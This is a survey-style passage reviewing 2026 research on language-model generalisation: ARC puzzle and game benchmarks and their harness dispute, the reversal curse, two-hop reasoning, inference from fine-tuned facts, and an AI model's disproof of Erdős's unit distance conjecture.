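*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapted the potemkin experiment to grid puzzles. After seeing the examples, a model had to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five other input-output pairs follow it, make up a new pair, repair a spoilt pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Each task was a separate request.

Five leading models from early 2026 solved 63% to 89% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles in the usual format, but passed all five tasks on only 21% to 58% of them. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%. Some of this drop occurs because failing any one task fails the puzzle. But writing the program was also hard on the new puzzles, with success rates of 6% to 25%, compared with 29% to 71% for working backwards. Kimi K2.5 scored lowest in the usual format, 24 points behind Claude Opus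 4.6, but drew level with it when a pass required all five tasks.

The models had the most trouble rejecting mistakes that people had made. On the new puzzles, they accepted between 47% and 71% of these mistakes as valid examples. A few of the mistakes may fit another rule that also explains the examples.

The paper also reports that when a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, the two answers agreed only about a fifth of the time. It calls this direct evidence of a potemkin-like failure, but the low agreement adds little, because a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program. The result does show that a model can write the right program and still make a mistake elsewhere, as can people who know a rule. No people took the five tasks for comparison, and most of the models ran at low reasoning settings.

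### Ten grids for every rule

A wrong rule has a fair chance of passing a single test grid by luck, so in *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave each task ten test grids, along with three examples. They wrote a generator that combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an operation to perform on them. They used it to make 1,600 new tasks, 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts, and checked the tasks by hand.

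The best of the eight open-weight models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.21% of the tasks and all ten in 23.17%. If its errors were independent, it would have solved all ten in only about 1%. In about 70% of the tasks, it got some grids right and others wrong. It may have found a rule that covered only part of the task, or found the right rule and applied it unreliably. The study did not have the models state their rules, so we can't tell which happened. The tasks seem solvable, since the models between them got all ten grids right in 68.88% of them.

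More examples can help a great deal. The researchers trained a small network of 18 million parameters on the example pairs. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of tasks when it had three examples per task, and in 58.3% when it had 24. The second figure is higher than any of the language models achieved with three examples. This network learned by changing its weights, so the result may not apply to a model that reads examples in its context.

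Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state, as a long list of numbers, after it had read a task's three examples, and compared the lists from different tasks. They labelled each task by its concept and by the operation it required, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects. They measured how often a task's list was closer to that of a task with the same label than to that of a task with a different label, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. In the layer with the strongest grouping, the figure was 73.4% for operations and 64.5% for concepts. When they compared only tasks whose grids looked alike, the figure for operations was still 71.6%.

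So the model had formed a category that covers many different scenes, but not the one the puzzles' designers intended. It represented two tasks about moving objects similarly even if one concerned what lies inside a shape and the other what lies above it. The researchers did not test whether altering these representations changed the answers, so the model may not use this grouping to solve the puzzles.

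### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the examples with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys and sometimes click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. In the game LS20, for example, the player moves around a board towards a goal that opens only if a figure in the corner matches the goal's figure in shape, colour and orientation. Certain floor tiles rotate the corner figure or change its colour or shape. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine and extend what the earlier ones introduced.

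The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because exploring costs actions and a player who understands the game quickly needs fewer. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game. The human baseline for a level is the action count of the middle performer among those who completed it, such as the third best of five. For a level that the model completes,

level score = (human baseline / model's actions)²

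If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 would score 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A model that completes the first three levels with twice the baseline number of actions, then gets stuck, scores 0.25 × 6/15 = 10% for the game.

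ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished all its levels. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records of the public games that the average tester scored 48%.

Even so, models scored far lower when the test came out in March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%.

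### Winning a level with a false theory

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looks for the reasons in 160 records of their play. Other AI models first sorted the errors, and a person checked the findings.

The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. In a game about painting, Opus saw by its fourth action that one key turned a bucket and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined these into a plan to turn the bucket the right way and then dip it. Opus and GPT-5.5 also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted actions testing rules from those games. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the game LS20 as a version of Breakout.

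The third problem is the closest to ConceptARC's unintended rules. In the game KA59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The level was simple enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept its theory, tried to "fill" each target by clicking on it and never recovered.

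Opus tended to settle early on a theory and act on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including the right ones, but did not commit to any of them. In a game about reflections, it named the mirror effect and then considered Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize describes Opus's error as wrong compression and GPT-5.5's as a failure to compress.

*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) compared people with a small open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in the game LS20. In one play, the model stepped on a white plus that turned the key to match the goal. It misinterpreted this as collecting the plus, then walked to the goal, which opened and ended the level. The goal would have opened under either interpretation, so this success gave no evidence of which was right, and the model corrected itself only several turns later. Of 18 people who completed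 the game, nine turned the key again before going to the goal, which undid the match but let them see the tile work a second time. Only one of four comparable plays by the model included such a step. The researchers acknowledge that people may have had other reasons for going back. Players who finish a game are also not a random sample.

The model also sometimes failed to use a rule it had noticed. On the third level, it mentioned the new colour tile in all four of its published plays, but in three of them it first walked to the goal with the wrong colour and lost a life. All seven people whose recordings the researchers replayed went to the colour tile before the tile that turns the key.

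Telling the model to check its reasoning did not help. The researchers returned to points where it had overlooked a fact and asked for its next step 16 times with each kind of help. In one game, the step matched that of a successful play about half the time with no help, 3 times with general advice to check, and 15 times with a note that stated the missing fact. The first hint about the fortress story also worked by pointing to what mattered. Over whole games, however, a package of such notes and other aids made no measurable difference. Training the model to check its rules more often did make it check more, but it completed fewer levels in the same time.

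Failing a game once is also weak evidence that a model cannot win it. When Aioanei and colleagues restarted failed plays from four decision points and gave the model no help, it completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts.

### The harness dispute

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
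| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Part of this rise comes from a change in the harness, the software around the model, rather than from better models. As *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains, a harness for these games can show the board as an image, as symbols or as a list of changes. It also determines what the model remembers and which tools it has.

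ARC Prize at first published official scores only for a plain setup without tools. It argued that a truly general system should not need special software for a new task, and that a clever harness can contain much of its designers' intelligence. Results from a Duke University harness supported this, raising Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but leaving it at 0% on another.

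In July, OpenAI objected that the plain setup was not neutral. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, as it does in its own products, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of OpenAI's next model found a larger effect.

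ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two approaches on games that are not public. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other approach, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
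| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-6 Astra needed a lot of reasoning to reach 62.7% with the standard harness, but the amount of reasoning hardly affected its score with the Provider Adapter. Preserved reasoning may not fully explain the gap between the two setups, which is just as wide at the lowest reasoning setting, where there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. The way they handle long conversations probably matters too.

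ARC Prize now says that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard harness puts every company's model in the same conditions and tests whether it can decide for itself what to write down. The Provider Adapter tests what a model can do with the memory its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The standard harness is like wiping a player's memory after every move and leaving them a notebook. Neither harness tells the model anything about the games, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is a difference in performance, and the higher score is the better guide to competence.

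ARC Prize's testing policy is to label the harness used for each score, but its summary table, the source of most of the scores above, gives one unlabeled figure per model. GPT-6's 99.95% matches the Provider Adapter result, so the November scores probably come from that kind of setup too.

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 85.1% on the public games in a harness that let it write and run a program simulating each game. The people whose results set the baseline had no such tools. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that recent models may have been trained on the public games, so near-perfect scores on them are little evidence of how well the models would do on unseen games.

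### Earlier verdicts on generalisation

In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that the reasoning of leading models was "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that they could reason well only about things their training had covered. The ARC-AGI-3 paper repeated this in the spring and said that human reasoning has no such limit. ARC Prize also expected that, even if a model solved the games, it would need many more actions than people.

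GPT-6 Astra disproved that prediction. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level. ARC Prize accepts that the model has surpassed people on its measure. It also says that leading models now tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as a person.

The earlier verdict was partly fair to the models available. GPT-5.6 Sol remained below the average human tester even after OpenAI had restored its memory. But the verdict treated models' failures so far as a limit on what they could do, and some of those failures came from the test setup. Opus 4.7, for example, played in the standard harness, and ARC Prize found that it had won a level without learning the game. This may have been partly because it could no longer see the reasoning with which it had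 won.

A remaining objection is that developers may have trained their newer models on similar games. The ARC-AGI-3 paper raised this suspicion about the older puzzles, because Gemini 3 referred to the digits by their ARC colours without being told which digit stood for which colour. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the games' format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with familiar mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak game could be an isolated case, and Ning agreed that Opus 5 had made some broader gains.

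If a model has practised on similar games, ARC-AGI-3 tests nearer transfer than its designers intended, but the model still has to find the rules of the hidden games itself. It is also harder to win these games with an unintended rule than to solve ConceptARC puzzles with one, because a false theory that works on one level tends to fail on the next, as Opus 4.7's did in KA59. Completing every level in fewer actions than most people need is therefore better evidence that a model has found the rules than a single correct grid. GPT-6 Astra's notes also suggest that it found the rules, because it invented a compact shorthand for each game's objects, rules and planned moves.

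Nobody seems to have asked the leading models of November 2026 to state their rules on ConceptARC or to attempt PotARCin's five tasks, so we don't know how often they still reach correct grids through unintended rules. A model that does well on puzzles may also do badly on games. Inkling 2 Small, which ARC Prize listed that month, scored 81.7% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. As ARC Prize acknowledges, even its games have fixed goals and rules that always work the same way, which makes them much simpler than most situations in which people have to discover how something works.

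## Connecting newly taught facts with existing knowledge

A model can get a new fact from its context, as in most of the tests so far, or from fine-tuning. The source can determine whether the model draws even the simplest conclusion from the fact. This difference matters little for people. Someone who has read that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can normally say who the first woman in space was, with or without the book in hand.

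### The reversal curse

For *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities that no model could already know about, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that put the name first, 30 that put the description first, and 30 that appeared in both orders. They included the last group to help the model learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact appeared in at least 30 wordings. After training, they asked GPT-3 new questions about the first two groups.

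| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When given the description of a celebrity from the first group, GPT-3 assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. A larger dataset, other models and other training settings made no difference. However, models could easily infer that B is A when "A is B" was in their context.

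The researchers suggest that training on a sentence about Daphne Barrington adjusts the weights so that her name makes the description more likely. In their account, this doesn't make her name more likely when the model is given the description, because it never had to predict the name from the description.

Real facts seem to show the same pattern. Asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 answered correctly 79% of the time. When the researchers took the pairs it got right and asked it to name the child from the parent's name, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker than that from the first experiment, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training data put the parent first. OpenAI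 may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold personal information, though Llama models without such training had the same difficulty.

People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet from Z to A. But Berglund and colleagues knew of no case in which people could not do it at all.

### The same facts in context and in training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its context. When the set was very large, they left some documents out of the context. They tested the model by comparing the probabilities it gave to several possible answers.

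With the invented celebrities, Gemini was nearly perfect in context and close to 0% after fine-tuning. Guessing among the four names would have given about 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always chose names that had followed descriptions in its training, which belonged to other celebrities. Its score therefore reflects this bias as well as a failure to make the inference.

Other tests used made-up words. In one, Gemini was taught that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. In another, it was taught that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, which implies that all troff are yomp. Gemini did better on both tests when it was given the facts in context than when it was fine-tuned on them, but the advantage on the reversals was smaller than with the celebrities. The made-up words may partly explain this, since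 Gemini's score in context also fell sharply when the researchers gave the celebrities nonsense names. After fine-tuning, Gemini got some syllogisms right, perhaps because a few can be completed by word association.

Giving the model the facts in context did not always have such a clear advantage over fine-tuning. The largest dataset described 110 kinds of animals and objects, with real relationships but invented words. For example, gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals) and abmes are rony (warm-blooded), so gruds are rony. On this dataset, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, probably because other statements in the data supported the same conclusion. When the only fact given about a category was the larger category it belonged to, the model had trouble working out its other properties with either method. On some tests, including the syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did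 worse with the facts in context than after fine-tuning.

### Training on the model's own inferences

Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by first having a language model write down what followed from the training documents. In one version, the model rephrased and reversed each sentence on its own. In the other, it had the whole training set in its context and listed what followed from one document in light of the rest. They added these inferences to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set gave much better scores than fine-tuning on the original, and often better scores than putting the documents in the context.

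The additions contained no new facts, only conclusions that were implicit in the documents but that models had not drawn through ordinary fine-tuning. A model can combine two statements when both are in its context, and the extra training then stores the result. The researchers compare this to what the psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls learning by thinking, in which someone gains usable knowledge without new information. The students who explained worked examples to themselves did much the same.

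This method moves the inference to an earlier stage, when the facts are rephrased for training, and does not show that the weights have become better at making inferences. The rephrasing instructions included an example that turned "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips", so many of the reversals in the test had probably appeared in the new training data in almost the same words.

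In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also added explanations to examples of a procedure. They invented a mathematical operation, loosely modelled on differentiation, that turns 35^*x* × sin *x* into sin *x* × 35^*x* + *x*^35 × meep *x*. With eight training examples, fine-tuning worked better when each answer began with a remark about the kinds of function involved. The same remark placed after the answer did not help. This suggests that the remark helped mainly as a written step while the model was answering, and less by changing what the model learned from the example. Remarks written by a language model did not help either.

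### Reversals in 2026

Small models trained in the ordinary way still show the reversal curse. In April 2026, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry reported accuracy near 0% on reversed questions in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised accuracy to 50% in a one-billion-parameter model by changing the mix of training data.

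Coda-Forno and colleagues tested a different remedy, training the model to fill in hidden parts of each sentence. This raised Gemma 3 4B's score on the invented celebrities to 45.0%. BERT, an older kind of model that reads the words on both sides of a gap, reached 86.4%. But both models fell back to 0% if the training never hid the celebrity's name, so they could give the name only if they had practised predicting names.

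The researchers also looked at the models' internal states for signs that a fact and its reverse had become one piece of knowledge. In Gemma, they found no stronger link between a fact and its reverse than between the fact and an unrelated one. They conclude that the training stored the reverse as a separate entry, though their method could detect only simple (linear) links.

Larger models have usually stored a fact but cannot always retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the text that comes before it in the article. It counted as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model may have stored the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk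 club, but be unable to say which famous band played its first gig there.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones, except in multiple-choice form, where the models recognised the right answer equally well in both directions. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues liken this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Their standard is strict, since a model that gets one of the four questions wrong does not count as knowing the fact. But other texts may state many of these facts in the opposite order, which would make reversal look easier than it is.

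### Joining two facts

Another simple inference combines two facts that the model learned separately. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about invented people. One document might say that Russ is married to Hay and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training also included questions that required both facts. The researchers then asked the same kind of question about the other pairs, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

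The models could recall the individual facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For Llama 3 8B, the results depended on where the facts came from.

| Source of the two facts | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, in separate documents | Chance level |
| Fine-tuning, in the same document | Above chance |
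| The context | Above chance |
| One from fine-tuning, one from the model's original training | About 20% |

In the last case, Llama learned, for example, that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala. The researchers then asked who created her favourite language, which Llama might already know about Scala. Llama remembered over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so a model that always combined the two facts when it knew both would have scored about 64%. Llama scored roughly a third of that, but it could not have done so by memory alone, because the people were invented.

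Balesni and colleagues suggest why models find it so hard to combine two newly learned facts. A model trained on the fact that Russ is married to Hay learns to produce "Hay" as an answer. Training on Hay's birthplace teaches it to recall that place when "Hay" appears in the text it is reading. To say where Russ's spouse was born without first writing the spouse's name, the model has to work from a name that isn't in the text. Writing "Hay" first solves the problem because the model can then read the name.

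*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this from a small network trained on symbols. The network learned all the single facts and some questions that combined two of them. It could then answer a new combined question if the second fact had already served as the second step of a question in training, but never if it had seen that fact only on its own. Its upper layers had learned to turn a finished answer into output, but had not learned to look up such a fact from an intermediate result. When the researchers ran the network's layers twice, the second pass could use the result of the first, and the network succeeded on every kind of question. Neither study explains why Llama could join a new fact to an old one.

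Large models have become better at combining facts learned in their original training. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2 hop and 3 hop latent no CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Always giving the most common answer would have scored less than 5%.

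| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. Gemini's 60% came from a prompt that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers have nothing to do with Tesla, but they give the model more text to process before it answers. Without them, Gemini scored 46%. Its reasoning cannot be switched off, so there is also a small chance that it did some hidden reasoning.

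Putting the facts in the prompt again made the questions easier. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 from memory, but answered two-step and three-step questions perfectly when the prompt included tables of the relevant facts and repeated them. But the tables reduce the task to matching entries, so this tests joining facts with hardly any recall.

The ability to answer two-step questions without written steps seems to appear late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) reports that only models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got about half of the simplest such questions right. Most smaller models were close to guessing, though all of them got at least 99% of the one-step questions right. Even the largest models lost most of their advantage when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text. In ordinary use, reasoning models can avoid this difficulty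 by writing down the intermediate fact, provided they detect that it is needed.

### Working out what nobody stated

Fine-tuned models sometimes go well beyond what is written in any training document. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the distances from an unnamed "City 50337" to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, such as Sydney, at 16,900 kilometres. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle, and three are normally enough to fix its position. No document stated that the city was Paris or that it was in France.

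When the researchers asked for the names of five such cities, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time. It could also use what it had worked out to say what people eat there, giving the right food an average probability of 57% even though the other options came from neighbouring countries.

Other models learned unnamed functions from single input-output pairs, such as 19 giving 6. They could often write the definition (divide by three and round down) and work backwards from an output to an input, though they had only seen the input first. Treutlein and colleagues think the reversal curse didn't apply here because the models already knew how to invert simple functions. Models that learned from coin flips could tell to some extent whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, a difference that takes at least 122 flips to establish with 90% confidence. But the method was unreliable.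 Models had trouble with more complicated functions and usually failed to identify a mixture of two functions that had no names.

Contrary to the usual pattern, GPT-3.5 did worse on these tasks with the examples in its context than after training on them. The comparison was uneven, because the context held at most 200 examples while training used thousands, and the model could not reason in writing. However, going from 10 examples to 200 made little difference. Context may work better for deducing something from a single sentence, while training may work better for learning a pattern spread across thousands of examples.

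The answers were all things the models already knew, such as Paris or division by three. A model had to connect a new label to a familiar idea, but it did not have to discover a new principle. The same is true of related results. In an earlier experiment that Treutlein and colleagues describe, models trained on sentences such as "Pangolin AI responds in German" then behaved as described without seeing any examples of the behaviour. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites work in which models trained on examples of a behaviour could then describe it.

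### Arithmetic without zero

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, tested whether a model could reach an idea missing from its training, in this case zero. They trained small networks, the largest about the size of GPT-2, on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. None of the sums added or subtracted zero or came to zero, and the digit 0 appeared only at the end of answers such as 10. The networks learned these sums well but failed on problems such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0, and more training did not help. Two models with a billion parameters also failed after the researchers replaced the digits the models knew with new symbols.

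A few examples made a large difference. A network that had first trained on ordinary text got more than 60% of the zero problems right when 64 of the 10,000 sums involved zero, and more than 90% when 1,024 did. Networks without that earlier training needed about twice as many examples to do equally well. The researchers had removed digits and mathematical symbols from the text but left in number words, so the network may already have been trained on the word "zero".

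When the researchers left out each of the other digits in turn, the middle digits were easiest and nine, like zero, was among the hardest. In base 8, where seven is the highest digit, zero and seven were the hardest. The networks seem to have been better at filling a gap between familiar digits than at going beyond them.

The result doesn't show that people would have succeeded. In the networks' training, zero was only a mark for an empty place, which is how the Babylonians used their symbol. By the paper's account, more than 2,400 years passed between the origins of zero and Brahmagupta's definition of it as a number in AD 628. As with plus and quus, the training sums fit more than one rule for the missing cases. The networks could not reason in writing, and the experiment doesn't test the much larger models of late 2026.

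### True in principle or merely common

A model may also have to learn from its training data which facts have a reason behind them. Aeroplanes have wings and carry passengers, but only having wings is part of what makes something an aeroplane. Some psychologists have argued that nobody could learn this distinction from associations between words, because sentences stating either kind of fact have the same form.

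In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024) asked 84 people to rate such statements from −3 (false) to +3 (true). "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9, and 2.6 when people judged whether aeroplanes have wings because they are aeroplanes. The score for the statement about passengers fell from 1.8 to 0.6. The difference between the two kinds of property remained after the researchers accounted for how common each property is.

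The apparent ability of six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, to distinguish the two kinds of property largely disappeared once the researchers allowed for how common the properties were. GPT-3.5 still distinguished them slightly, and GPT-4 did so clearly. GPT-4's ratings of individual statements also correlated fairly well with people's (0.61), compared with 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and 0.21 to 0.28 for the older models.

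The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers did not test all the models in the same way. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions as the people, but for the older models they measured how similar the internal representations of "airplanes" and "have wings" were. A similarity score cannot take account of the word "because", which led people to rate wings and passengers differently. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 avoids this problem and suggests that a model can learn the distinction without any experience of aeroplanes. However, both models had further training in answering questions, so text alone may not account for GPT-4's success.

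## Solving open mathematical problems and doing research work

The experiments on combining facts require links of two or three steps, but models have made much longer connections in mathematics. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture about distances between points, part of a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The proof applies number theory to a question in geometry, so it is strong evidence against the view that models cannot connect distant parts of what they know.

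### The unit distance problem

Among *n* points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid gives almost 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points. Erdős found that the same grid does better if we count pairs at a longer distance and then shrink the grid until that distance is one unit. For example, most points in a large grid have 12 others at distance 5, reached by going 5 across, 3 across and 4 up, or the equivalent moves in other directions.

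| Distance before shrinking | Its square as a sum of two squares | Points at that distance | Pairs per point, ignoring edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1² + 0² | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5² + 0², 4² + 3² | 12 | 6 |
| √325 | 18² + 1², 17² + 6², 15² + 10² | 24 | 12 |

Longer distances can give more pairs per point, but they need larger grids. The best grids have about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that the exponent also approaches 1 for the best arrangements of any kind. The model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed *ε* greater than 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + *ε*) pairs.

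Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a simplified version with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, wrote that he would have recommended the original paper to a leading journal without hesitation if a person had written it.

### From the plane to many dimensions and back

The grid point (*a*, *b*) can stand for the number *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. In this number system, the prime 5 splits into two factors, 2 + *i* and 2 − *i*. Dividing the first by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, a step of length 1. Other primes that split provide more steps of this kind. Erdős's grid therefore already used number theory, with one fixed number system and more and more primes.

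The model did the reverse by fixing a set of primes and using larger and larger number systems, called number fields, in which those primes split into more and more factors. The number of ways to combine the factors, and so the number of steps of length 1, grows exponentially with the size of the system.

Each number in such a system has *f* coordinates, and each coordinate is a point in a plane. The proof takes the numbers in a bounded region and keeps only one coordinate of each, which gives a set of points in the plane. The steps have length 1 in every coordinate, so a point moved by one of them often stays in the region and forms a pair with its starting point.

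If this produces at most *A*^*f* points and at least about *B*^*f* pairs, then

exponent ≥ log *B* / log *A*

For example, if *A* were 100 and *B* were 110, the exponent would be about 1.02 however large *f* became. Making *B* larger than *A* is difficult because larger number fields tend to become more complicated in ways that cancel the gain. A theorem by Golod and Shafarevich gives an infinite sequence of fields, called a class field tower, in which these complications stay under control. In the simplified proof, the exponent is only about 1 + 6.24 × 10^−38. The proof therefore guarantees more pairs than points only when the number of points has about 5 × 10^36 digits, but this is enough to refute a conjecture about what happens as *n* grows without limit.

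The tools already existed. Alon and colleagues trace the main ideas to earlier papers in number theory, and others had used class field towers to design codes and pack spheres in many dimensions. Applying these tools to points in a plane was much less expected. In Scientific American's article *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

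### What the experts had missed

Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, thinks people missed the construction because finding it required an unlikely combination of effort and knowledge. A mathematician would have to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove something Erdős believed, keep trying other number fields, and know enough about class field towers to see that suitable fields exist.

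Will Sawin explains that the obvious generalisation of Erdős's grid, using another fixed number field, gives the same bound, so nothing suggests that changing the field will help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number fields and had thought of letting the fields grow, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that experts like the nine could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, if someone had brought them together and asked them to look for one. If she is right, the experts were like the students who remembered the fortress story but didn't think of using it, whereas the model found its counterexample without a hint.

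Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient set of hints takes *k* bits to write down, and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

2^*k* + *t*

The first term is included because an expert without hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to let the number fields grow while keeping the primes small. Gowers suspects the full list of hints would be fairly short. He was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because he could imagine the model trying many things and getting lucky.

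The model's recorded reasoning gives some support to this picture. According to Arul Shankar, the model spent most of its effort on counterexamples and moved quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics. But once it reached the crucial idea, it worked methodically towards the proof. Shankar concludes that current models can have original ideas and carry them out.

Another system later found the same approach. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a harness in which many agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the problem without internet access. The harness carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next, and after 15 rounds the agents had produced a 22-page draft that used the same central construction. The researchers chose the problem knowing that the conjecture was false, but the result suggests that more than one model can find the idea, given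 enough organised search.

### Hundreds more problems

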